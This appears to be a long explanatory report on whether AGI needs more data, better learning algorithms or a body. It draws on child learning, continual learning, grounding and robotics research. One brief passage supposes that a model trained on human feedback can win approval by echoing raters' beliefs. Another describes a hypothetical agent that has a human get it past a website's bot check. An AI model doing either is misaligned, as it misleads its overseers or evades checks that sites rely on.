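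The byte count is also uncertain. Estimates of what the optic nerves carry range from about 1 to 10 megabits a second, which gives 7 to 72 terabytes by age four, so the child may have had less data than the model. Most of this visual data is repetition. A minute of looking at a wall adds 120 megabytes to LeCun's total but teaches the child almost nothing. Text is repetitive too, though much less so, and nobody has a good estimate of how much useful information either contains.

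Blind children are a more serious problem for the argument, because they receive none of the 115 terabytes yet still learn to talk and reason, sometimes with early delays. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a girl, blind from birth, who used the word "look" sensibly. When they asked her to look up, she reached upwards with her hands, whereas sighted children in blindfolds tilted their heads. Touch and hearing also supply a lot of data, as LeCun could reply. But if a child can develop general intelligence without any visual data, the number of visual bytes can't explain how children learn so much from so few words.

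### What the genome could hold

Another reply is that evolution gave babies the equivalent of pre-training, but the human genome is too small for evolution to have passed down anything like a table of trained weights. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so each letter carries two bits and the whole genome holds about 775 megabytes. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so the genome has about one bit for every 16,000 of them. A language model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 260 times as much space as the genome.

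The genome could still pass on skills, because a short set of instructions can build a large structure by repeating a pattern. Foals, for example, walk within hours of birth. But the genome can't specify billions of unrelated details. In Chollet's terms, a baby's inherited priors could amount to at most about 775 megabytes, leaving aside whatever the cell and the womb contribute. That is enough space for 130 million words of plain text, but much of the genome has no known function, and a good part of the rest builds organs and tissues outside the brain, such as the liver and bones.

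Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single letters of DNA, plus some longer insertions and deletions, so any inherited difference in how the two species learn has to fit in some tens of megabytes, a fraction of the whole genome. The genome also can't contain recent knowledge such as Portuguese or algebra. Adopted babies learn whatever language the people around them speak.

A compact genome could plausibly supply an interest in faces and voices, a rough layout for the senses, a set of rewards and a rule for changing synapses. This looks much more like a learning algorithm than pre-training. The programs developers use to train language models are also short, usually far smaller than the genome. So children do have a head start, but this mostly supports the view that machines lack a good algorithm.

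### A child's ration of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests how well current methods learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller contest. The latest round with published results ended in November 2025, and *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on its 32 models. That round introduced a limit on repetition, set at the equivalent of ten passes over the largest permitted text. As *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains, reading a thousand-word article ten times counts as one thousand words of text but ten thousand words of exposure.

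One test gives the model pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" and checks whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Some BabyLM models did about as well on this as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, but they did worse than people on comprehension tests. On a test of everyday knowledge, scores stayed close to the 50% that guessing would give.

| Text allowed | 2024 winner's design, best average on language tasks | Best new entry to the 2025 challenge |
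|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 57.3 | 58.3 |
| 100 million words | 63.0 | 58.4 |

No entry in the larger contest beat the previous year's winning design. The models that did well usually had a new training objective or network design, and in these two contests, scores were not strongly related to the amount of compute used. A separate contest allowed feedback from a larger "teacher" model, but this was less effective than training on ordinary text.

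Wilcox and colleagues (2025) concluded from the first round that a human-sized amount of text is enough for a model to learn robust linguistic generalisations, though not yet in a way that resembles how a child learns. This seems right for grammar, and it makes the 150,000-fold gap look less alarming, since a large model uses much of its text to learn facts rather than how to form sentences. The poor scores on everyday knowledge are harder to interpret, because these models had only text to learn from, while a child can also find out that cups break by dropping one.

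More important for AGI, Charpentier and colleagues found that the models could not reliably learn a new task from examples in a prompt, which is the one kind of learning a frozen model can still do. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 20 to 40 times as much text as the larger contest allows. Present networks seem to acquire the ability to learn quickly from a prompt by first learning slowly. The fourth round, which Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, adds Dutch and Chinese.

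### Learning words from a head camera

Other researchers have given models some of what a child sees. For the SAYCam project, three children wore head-mounted cameras for about two hours a week, from roughly 6 to 32 months of age. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) puts the total at 478 hours of recordings.

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and two colleagues at New York University published in *Science* a model trained on 61 hours of recordings from one child, about 1% of the child's waking hours over the recording period. One part of the model turned video frames into embeddings, and another did the same for the words people said. Training moved the embeddings of a frame and an utterance closer together if they came from the same moment and further apart if they didn't. Given a word and four pictures, the model chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the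 pictures showed unfamiliar objects on plain backgrounds, it was right about 35% of the time.

In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much usable data, this time from all three children. Their models again learned to connect words with objects, so the result did not depend on one child's data.

As Jiang and Yang (2026) point out in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, these models had an advantage that no child has, because they went through the shuffled recordings hundreds of times. Their system, BabyCL, goes through the video once, in chronological order. It keeps a store of earlier frames and another of earlier frames with their utterances, and trains on samples from both alongside the new material. With the same amount of training, it did better than other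 methods that learn from a stream, and came much closer to a model trained on shuffled data. BabyCL does see some moments more than once because of these stores, but brains also appear to replay recent events during sleep.

Together these studies are good evidence that a network can learn the names of common objects from a small part of a child's experience, without any built-in knowledge of language. But they cover only a fraction of what a toddler knows. According to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), the standard test set, which Jiang and Yang also used, has 26 kinds of object. A two-year-old typically knows hundreds of words, including verbs, and can often learn a new one after hearing it a few times.

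### Using more compute when data is fixed

Developers might be able to make up for a shortage of data with more computation. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asking how low the loss could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. That is about 150 million words, close to the number a child hears.

The usual approach soon failed. When they repeated the text too many times or enlarged the network too much, it overfitted, meaning that it learned quirks of the training text that didn't help on new text. A network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The remedy was a much stronger dose of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so discourages the network from memorising. The best setting for the largest networks was over 30 times the usual one. Larger networks then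 did better, according to this fit:

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

N is the number of weights in billions. At 1.4 billion weights the formula gives a loss of 3.47, and even an infinitely large network would lower it by only 0.04. Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further by training several networks from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. Three networks of 300 million weights each did better than the formula predicts for a single infinitely large network, and they estimated that an unlimited number of networks that size would reach 3.27. They also estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match an unlimited number of infinitely large networks.

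The gain may be larger for specialised material. When Kim and colleagues gave an existing model extra training in mathematics, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion.

A fivefold saving is useful, but it would take about seven such improvements, multiplied together, to close a 150,000-fold gap. The estimated limits also suggest that extra computation can't close it with present methods, although Kim and colleagues extrapolated those limits from fairly small networks. But adjusting weight decay and averaging networks are old ideas, and if they still save this much, developers had probably put little effort into learning from scarce text while fresh text was plentiful. Researchers are now trying other ways to spend compute on limited data. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), for example, studies networks that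 pass text through the same layers repeatedly, which adds calculation without adding weights.

### Why new learning erases old learning

People also keep learning throughout their lives, whereas a network that trains on something new tends to lose what it knew. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A network with only two weights can show how it happens. Suppose its output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

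and both weights are 1. It has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2. Now it has to learn that (1, 0) should give 3. The second weight has no effect on this input, so training changes only the first, from 1 to 3. The new answer is right, but the old input now gives 4.

The network could store both facts, since weights of 3 and −1 get both right. Training missed that solution because it used only the new example. Alternating between the two examples would have moved the weights step by step towards those values. This is why developers shuffle their training data, and why replaying old examples, as BabyCL does, protects old skills. Real networks also run out of capacity eventually, and then they lose some of what they have learned.

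Developers could update a language model every night on a user's new text, mixed with old text. Suppose a user produces 10,000 tokens a day and the company mixes in 100,000 old ones. At six FLOP per weight per token, updating a model with 100 billion weights takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or roughly nine cents' worth of chip time at $2 an hour and 40% of full speed. Serving the updated models is more expensive, because each user would have a separate 200-gigabyte set of weights, and a chip could no longer read each weight once for hundreds of users. Companies can reduce the cost by changing only a small add-on to the network for each user, but the add-on can hold less new information.

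### Attempts at learning that lasts

The simplest substitute for changing the weights is external memory, such as the notes that many products already save. Notes can be kept indefinitely and are easy to inspect and correct. They work well for facts, such as a customer's address, but less well for skills, because the network has to find the right note and work out how to apply it each time, like someone with a manual but no practice.

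Test-time training changes a model's weights while the model is in use. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT applied it to Chollet's ARC puzzles. For each puzzle, they made variations of its few examples, trained the model briefly on them and then asked for the answer. This raised accuracy as much as sixfold, which shows that gradient descent can learn quickly from very little data when the model already has the right background knowledge. But the researchers discarded the changes before each new puzzle, so the model kept nothing it had learned from earlier ones.

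A method called elastic weight consolidation tries to make changes permanent without replay. It estimates how much each old skill depends on each weight, then adds a penalty for moving the important ones:

total loss = new loss + λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ is that weight's importance and λ sets the strength of the protection. This protection reduces forgetting, but a network that protects many old skills has fewer weights free to change, so it learns less from new tasks.

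Google's approach, nested learning, makes different parts of a network learn at different speeds. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a frozen language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and can follow the present conversation but forms no new lasting memories. In an ordinary model, the layers that relate words to one another take in new information with every token, while the layers that store most of its knowledge never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues add blocks that update at intervals in between, such as every few hundred or few thousand tokens. Blocks that update often adapt quickly but soon forget, and the system can recover some of what they lose from the slower blocks, which keep information longer.

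In one experiment, a model had to learn two languages it hardly knew, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in its input, and then translate both into English. An ordinary model coped when it studied one language at a time. When it studied one after the other, it did little better than it did without the material. Each extra level of memory reduced the loss, and with three extra levels the system did nearly as well as the ordinary model did on each language separately. The system also beat elastic weight consolidation on three tests that kept adding new categories, such as 77 kinds of request to a bank.

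Learning two languages is far less than a person learns over a career, and the largest model in these tests had 8 billion weights. Behrouz and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting is not solved in general, because a network of limited size has to give something up to make room for new learning. Follow-up work has not yet settled the matter. *VisionHOPE* (2026) applies the part of the design that modifies its own learning rule to image recognition, and controls the size of each update to keep the process stable. That may help engineers build larger versions, but image recognition does not test whether learning lasts for years.

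### Telling a missing algorithm from a high cost

The clearest experiment on learning speed would be to record nearly everything a child sees and hears up to the age of four, about 80 times as much as SAYCam recorded for its most-studied child. Researchers could then train existing kinds of network on the recordings with more and more compute. If the networks came to name things, follow instructions and anticipate events about as well as a four-year-old, the gap would have been due to too little compute. If their scores levelled off far below that, more compute would not help, and either the algorithm is at fault or a recording is no substitute for acting. A new method that matched today's models on a thousandth of their text, with no more compute, would show that the algorithm was at fault. The flattening that Kim and colleagues estimate is modest evidence for this, though only for text.

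A company could test whether cost is the obstacle to continual learning by putting one model in a real job for a year and updating it every night, with as much replay (retraining on earlier data) as it needed. If the model kept its old skills and its new ones kept building on each other, even at great expense, the obstacle would be cost. If it stopped progressing even when retrained on everything it had seen, cheaper chips would not solve the problem.

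Byrnes's linear algebra test would also work here if researchers unfroze the weights and trained the model on a few textbooks, about as many as a student reads. If the model could extend the subject only after reading thousands of books on it, the algorithm would still lack something that students have.

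## Whether understanding can be had without a body

Children born blind learn to talk and reason, so general intelligence doesn't depend on sight. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks whether it depends on having any senses. Critics of language models often argue that they can't think because thought requires senses and they have none. Chalmers tries to show that thought doesn't require senses, but he doesn't claim that language models think, because there are other arguments against that.

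### Thinking with no senses at all

Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never sensed anything, not even its own body, and has no mental images. The philosopher Avicenna came close to this idea in the eleventh century when he described a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so they don't touch. Avicenna claimed that this man would still be sure of his own existence. But the man has working eyes and skin, so he isn't quite a pure thinker. A better example is an AI system with no inputs that judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

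Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless something shows otherwise. He considers whether all concepts consist partly of sensory experience, or whether all thinking involves the body, either of which might show that the system is impossible. He finds each claim plausible for some thoughts but poorly supported as an account of all thought. The concept of red probably draws on having seen red, but research on abstract concepts suggests that the concept of two needs no such experience.

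A pure thinker could think about logic, numbers, causes and itself, and could guess that something outside it was causing its thoughts. It couldn't fully grasp redness, loudness or what it is to walk, and it would know space only as mathematics. If it could also read and write, it could think about much more. Like most people who think about Barack Obama, it would never have met him, but after reading enough sentences about him it could think about Obama himself, because a chain of speakers connects the name to the man.

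People can conceive of many things that turn out to be impossible, and Chalmers accepts that someone might still discover a hidden link between thought and sensing. A bigger limitation for AGI is that his pure thinker starts out able to think. He says that a human born without working senses would very probably never develop thought. Because the pure thinker never had to develop thought, it is not a counterexample to Brooks's claim that intelligence develops only through acting.

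### How a network's numbers could refer to things

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the lists of numbers inside a language model could be about lemons, and not just about the word "lemon". They find that researchers use "grounding" for a word's link to any of five things: sensations and movements, other words, what another speaker means, entries in a database, or the thing the word stands for. They argue that only the last link solves Harnad's problem of how symbols get their meaning, because the others connect one representation with another.

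In a thought experiment meant to show that sensory data isn't enough, an implant records everything a person senses and every movement they make, from birth. Engineers collect recordings from millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds. The network would connect the word "lemon" with sourness, weight and the feel of squeezing, but it would have learned this from records of other people's experiences, without ever encountering a lemon itself. A model trained on text is in the same position, although its records are much poorer.

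Coelho Mollo and Millière base their own answer on philosophical theories about how brain states get their meaning. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, partly because smoke can't be wrong. Some neurons in the visual cortex fire when there is an edge in view, and evolution kept them because they did so. That history gives them a function, so if one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene. Learning can give a state a function in the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that reinforcement learning from human feedback can give language models' internal states this kind of history. For example, if human raters mark down false answers, training will favour internal states that track the facts.

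This is only as reliable as the raters. A model can also raise its score by giving answers that match what raters already believe, and the function of its states would then be to track opinions. Automatic tests of a program link the states to facts more firmly, but only to facts about programs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately leave open whether language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that it is then unclear what successful reference achieves. The complaint is fair, because by Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard an edge-detecting neuron refers to edges, and nobody thinks the neuron understands them. They have removed one objection to machine understanding, but a system would need much more than reference to understand anything.

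### An agent whose world is the internet

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) argues that an intelligent system needs a link between its symbols and something outside them, though not necessarily something physical. The paper defines embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. It compares five published definitions of intelligence, including Chollet's, and concludes that any system with four specific properties would satisfy all five.

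| Property | What it needs, according to Ma and Narayanan |
|---|---|
| Motivation | A ranking of situations as better or worse, based on something outside the symbols |
| Prediction | Only statistical patterns, so no grounding |
| Understanding of causes | Acting in surroundings with consistent rules and observing the results |
| Learning from experience | The same kind of ranking, and a way to find actions that lead to better situations |

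Nothing in the table requires a physical body. Ma and Narayanan illustrate this with an imagined language model that browses the internet, saves files as its memory and writes its own tools. A cooperative human sets the model's goals and carries out its instructions, such as getting past a website's check for bots, but contributes no ideas. If told to make a certain amount of money by a deadline, the agent might sell bug fixes and small programs, compare what each earns, and expand the most profitable line.

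The agent's reliance on a human's hands is a weak objection to the thought experiment, since a manager who runs a business by telephone also relies on other people's hands. A stronger objection is that Ma and Narayanan assume the agent is highly capable. Brooks asked how anything could become that capable without first learning to act in the physical world, and describing the finished agent doesn't answer his question. The agent also learned its language from people with bodies. The thought experiment may show that an intelligent system doesn't need a body, but it doesn't show that such a system could have developed if nobody had one.

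Ma and Narayanan also answer the worry that digital surroundings contain too little detail. By the sampling theorem, a computer can reconstruct a signal exactly from samples taken at more than twice the signal's highest frequency. People hear almost nothing above 20,000 cycles a second, so slightly more than 40,000 samples a second can capture everything they hear. Digital data can therefore be detailed enough, but digital surroundings as rich and consistent as real ones are so difficult to build that Ma and Narayanan concede artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodied systems.

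They make another concession about physical intuition, such as a sense of how objects fall or fit together. They say that intelligence doesn't need it and that a system could in theory learn it from images and sound, but that a body may be the only practical way to get it. This concession is larger than they suggest. People can work out in their heads whether a sofa will go round a bend in the stairs, and a machine that couldn't do this would fall short of a well-educated adult. If a system can in practice learn this only through a body, then AGI in practice needs a body, even on a purely cognitive definition.

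### What people born blind know about appearance

Studies of people who lack a sense provide some evidence about what language can teach. John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow and still suppose that yellow is a texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 people born blind and two sighted groups of 20 and 35. In one task, blind and sighted participants sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture or colour. They also measured how briefly and consistently sighted people described each feature.

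| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' sorting | Ease of description, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colour, the easiest feature to describe. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can work out that it has fur and wings. This method fails when an animal is unusual for its kind. For example, sighted participants put hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs in a separate pile for skin texture, but blind participants didn't.

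Individual blind people also knew less than the group averages suggest. Their rankings of animals by size agreed with a reference ranking about 50% of the time on average, compared with 81% for sighted people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* gives an example from the study: both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

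Bedny's group then asked what blind people understand about colour itself. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) compared 20 blind people with 19 sighted people. The blind participants knew fewer facts about which things have which colours, but they reasoned about colour much as the sighted participants did. They understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. They could also make sensible guesses about an invented object's colour from the kind of object it was.

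In a similar test in 2025, the group (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*) asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. Half were things whose makers have a reason to use many colours, such as a book of fairy tales, and half were things like an instruction manual. On average, a blind person's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people.

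All three gave more colours to the objects that had a reason to be colourful. The model's explanations still showed that it was imitating people who can see. In explaining its answer about instruction manuals, it referred to "most I've seen", although it had never seen one.

### How people born without arms recognise actions

Mirror neurons are brain cells that fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches the same action. One theory based on them holds that an observer understands an action by silently rehearsing it in the part of the brain that controls movement. This theory predicts that people need their own limbs to understand other people's movements, so someone born without arms, who has never had arm movements to rehearse, should find other people's arm movements hard to follow.

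Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, studied five people born with missing or severely shortened arms. Across eight experiments, they perceived, predicted and remembered arm movements about as well as other people, though with some variation between individuals.

The researchers later added three people and revised part of their conclusion. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) compared the eight with 27 people who had typical limbs. Everyone watched increasingly long clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. Both groups typically needed a little under a second to recognise an action.

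A harder test showed the actor only as 12 moving dots. The seven participants who had legs typically recognised 10 of 20 arm actions, and the control group 14. They recognised 18 of the actions that didn't depend on the arms, and the control group 17. They had almost no trouble with the same arm actions on ordinary video, so the dots caused the difficulty. Rehearsing a movement apparently helps when the view is poor, but people don't need it to recognise an ordinary action.

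The people in these studies all have bodies. A blind child learns about size and shape by touch, and someone born without arms still walks and handles things in other ways. The studies therefore count against claims that a particular concept needs a particular sense or limb, but not against Brooks or Smith and Gasser, who say only that a learner needs some way to act and sense the results. Dreyfus even expected bodily skills to carry over from one part of the body to another.

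The studies also show that experience affects the details. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that, when asked to express words through silent gestures, blind people used fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but not for objects they could handle.

### What language models recover from text

GPT-4's answers about colourfulness are more relevant to disembodied systems, because the model had no senses. Earlier experiments had looked for such knowledge inside language models. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the way language models represented colour words partly matched a standard map of which colours look similar to people. For instance, people see red as closer to orange than to green. Words for similar colours may also appear together more often.

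In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could use such structure. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Patel and Pavlick drew small grids out of text characters and showed GPT-3 a few examples of words such as "left" or "north" matched with positions. The model could then apply related words it hadn't seen matched with positions. It also did well when asked for the numerical codes of new colours, though some of those codes may have appeared on web pages in its training text. It still succeeded on the grid task when the researchers rotated the grids, which it is much less likely to have copied from that text.

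The rotated grids also show that relations between words don't determine which side "left" refers to. If "left" and "right" were swapped in every English text, the two words would still be opposites and would still have the same relation to "up" and "down". A few examples can show which side is meant, and GPT-3 inferred much of the rest from them. This fits Harnad's idea that a small stock of grounded words can support a large vocabulary, but the model needed only examples in text, which someone else supplied.

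Other kinds of meaning are harder to recover. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from thousands of people. The ratings covered general features, such as how pleasant a thing is, as well as how much people experience it through each sense or through actions with parts of the body such as the hands, mouth or legs. The models' ratings matched people's best on features that involved neither the senses nor movement, less well on sensory features and least well on movement.

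This is good evidence that text conveys some parts of a concept better than others. But models also trained on images matched people more closely on features related to sight. That improvement came from more varied data, without a body, and similar data about movement might narrow the remaining gap too.

A model can also perform well without a coherent picture of the world. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks gave valid directions nearly every time. The researchers then tested whether the networks had learned a consistent map, in which two routes that end at the same junction allow the same turns afterwards. The networks often failed this test, and the maps reconstructed from their answers included streets that could not exist. When the researchers forced a detour at about 1% of turns, the share of valid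 routes fell to roughly two-thirds.

A network trained on written lists of turns from the shortest routes through the city recovered a much worse map than one trained on lists of turns from random wandering. Neither network had a body, so the lack of one doesn't seem to be the main cause of the first network's poor map. The second network's training text included more of the wrong turns a driver can take, and how to continue after them.

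### Physical reasoning without a robot

Researchers can test a neural network's physical intuition without a robot by borrowing a method from studies of babies, who look longer at events that seem impossible. They show the network one video in which a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again, and another in which the ball vanishes. They then check whether the second video produces a larger prediction error.

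In early 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, reported results for V-JEPA, a JEPA trained on ordinary videos to predict summaries of missing parts. On a test called IntPhys, it picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs. A version trained on only about a week of video still did better than chance. Models that predicted every pixel, and language models that could process video, scored close to chance.

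The success was limited to simple scenes. IntPhys 2, which Meta released later that year, tested the same sort of knowledge in more complicated scenes. Most models scored around the 50% expected from guessing, while people were almost always right. On VSI-Bench, a test from late 2024 on distances, directions and layouts in videos of rooms, people scored about 79% and the best model scored under 50%.

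These scores come from models much older than the best ones of late 2026, so they are better evidence about whether understanding needs a body than about what current models can do. V-JEPA never touched anything, so watching alone can teach a system that hidden objects continue to exist. The failures in harder scenes could come from too little video, the wrong training method or a lack of practice at acting.

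### How to find out whether acting matters

Held and Hein's kitten experiment suggests a way to separate these explanations. In 2021 Georg Ostrovski and colleagues at DeepMind ran a software version of it. One network learned to play Atari games, while an identical one learned from the same recordings without choosing any moves. When the passive network then played for itself, it often did far worse. Letting it generate about a tenth of its own training data removed much of the difference. Acting gives a learner information about its own mistakes, which another player's recordings may not contain. But all the acting took place inside a video game, so the result supports Ma and Narayanan's emphasis on interaction more than it supports a need for a physical body.

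A larger experiment could compare three systems with the same design and training compute. One would learn from text and video, another would also act in software, and the third would also control a robot. Researchers would test all three on unfamiliar problems with no physical content, such as planning a budget or extending a mathematical theory, and on written problems about objects and space.

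If the system with the robot did better at budgets and mathematics, and the others couldn't catch up with more data and compute, that would be strong evidence that general intelligence needs a body. If it did better only on problems about objects and space, a body would provide one kind of knowledge, and the next question would be whether enough video or simulation could replace it. If the system that acted in software did as well as the one with the robot on everything, there would be no practical reason to give AGI a physical body, at least if AGI is defined by mental tasks.

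The closest existing comparison tested only the effect of images. Chalmers notes that OpenAI gave law and other exams to versions of GPT-4 trained with and without images, and that the two versions usually scored the same or very similarly.

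## What robots can and cannot yet learn

A model that does well on a law exam may still be unable to load a dishwasher. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, says that picking up a coffee mug, which involves geometry, the motion of the hand and contact with the cup, is much more complex than predicting the next word.

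Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has refined animals' ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find seeing and walking easy because large, old parts of the brain control them unconsciously.

The evolutionary age of a skill explains why people misjudge which tasks are hard, but it is a poor guide to what machines will learn next. Recognising objects by sight is also an ancient ability, and neural networks became good at it in 2012, once researchers had about a million labelled photographs. The supply of data may matter more than evolutionary age. People have published trillions of words and billions of pictures, but hardly anyone has recorded their muscle activity.

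Two tests follow from LeCun's complaints. The first is whether a robot can do the chores a ten-year-old can do, the first time someone asks. The second is whether a car can learn to drive as quickly as a teenager.

### From pictures to motor commands

Most of the robots that come closest to passing the chores test run on vision-language-action models. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence. It builds on a Google model of 4 billion weights that had already learned from text and pictures, so it could recognise a teapot before it controlled a robot. A smaller added network of 860 million weights, called the action expert, produces the movements. The system receives images from up to four cameras and the positions of the robot's joints, but it has no sense of touch.

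Training resembles next-token prediction, with movements in place of words. The training data includes recordings of people operating robots by remote control, robots acting on their own and people doing tasks by hand, along with material from the web. For each moment in a robot recording, the model learns to give a high probability to the movements that came next:

maximise the average of log π(next 50 actions | recent observations, prompt)

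Simply predicting the average movement would fail. If half the operators steered an arm around the left of a cup and half around the right, the average path would hit the cup. The action expert avoids this with a method called flow matching. In its usual form, training mixes the true actions a with random noise ε, in a proportion τ between 0 and 1, and the network v learns which way to move from the noise towards the actions:

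x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

loss = ‖v(x, τ, observations, prompt) − (a − ε)‖²

To act, the system starts with fresh noise and moves it in the predicted direction, in five steps. Some starting noise leads to the left-hand path and some to the right-hand one, but little of it leads into the cup. A full cycle goes like this:

1. A planning model reads a task such as "clean the kitchen" and names the next step, such as "open the fridge door".
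2. An image model can draw what the cameras should see once the robot has done that step.
3. The main model combines the drawing and the step with the camera images and joint positions, and produces 50 actions, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 to 25 actions, and the model calculates again.

The prompt also includes labels for speed, for quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and for whether the robot made a mistake. Ai and colleagues can therefore train on clumsy and failed attempts, then ask for quality 5 and no mistakes when the robot is working. They tested this by training eight models to fold laundry. Performance kept improving as they added lower-quality recordings with the labels, whereas extra recordings could make the model worse if the labels were left out.

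### A ten-year-old's chores

Ai and colleagues tried the system in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it three to six instructions in a row. It followed far more of them than the company's earlier models did. Across all their tests, it often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks it had trained on, and 60% to 80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. The company ran these tests itself, and the researchers admit that with so much training data, they can't always tell whether a task is new.

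A robot with an 80% chance of success at each of five chores should finish all five about one time in three.

The robot could do short new tasks, such as scooping rice into a cooker, without extra training, but not longer ones. When the researchers asked it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, the task was too complicated, but it managed to load the fryer when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then trained the planning model on those spoken instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. A ten-year-old who had never used an air fryer might need the same help, but would probably remember the steps the next day without further training.

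Other companies also report strong results. Google DeepMind claimed in 2025 that its Gemini Robotics model performed more than twice as well as other leading models on a test of generalisation. Generalist, a California start-up, released a model called GEN-1 in April 2026. According to Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026), the model succeeds up to 99% of the time on some tasks with about an hour of robot data per task. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* describes robots repeating dexterous tasks hundreds of times in a row.

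"Up to 99%" describes GEN-1's best results, achieved after an hour of practising a task rather than on the first attempt. Generalist concedes, according to The Robot Report, that GEN-1 can't solve every task and that some jobs need more than 99% reliability. On this evidence, robots still fail LeCun's test of chores, but they now manage some new household tasks more often than not.

### The 100,000-year data gap

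Robots have far less data to learn from than large vision-language models do. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train one of these models. The largest set of recordings he knew of from robots operated by remote control lasted about one year, and people had taken nearly a year to collect it. At that rate, collecting as much robot data as a vision-language model is trained on would take about 100,000 years.

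The estimate assumes that a robot needs as much new data as a language model does. That is probably too pessimistic, because π0.7 begins with a model that has already learned from text and pictures. Goldberg also assumes that data is collected at a constant rate, but the rate has not stayed constant. *Training power laws translate to robotics* reports that Generalist used more than 270,000 hours (31 years) of recordings for GEN-0, the model before GEN-1. Five months later, GEN-1 had 500,000 hours (57 years). The company calls this "physical interaction" data, which need not come from robots, so the comparison with Goldberg's one year is rough.

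If that growth continued, the total would reach 100,000 years in about five more years. Recording that much at an assumed $20 an hour would cost roughly $18 billion. Closing the gap would therefore be expensive but possible, since the largest feasible training run might cost $46 billion or more by 2030.

Companies would rather find a cheaper source of training data. Goldberg writes that simulation already works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is unreliable for handling objects. Friction depends on microscopic details of a surface, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

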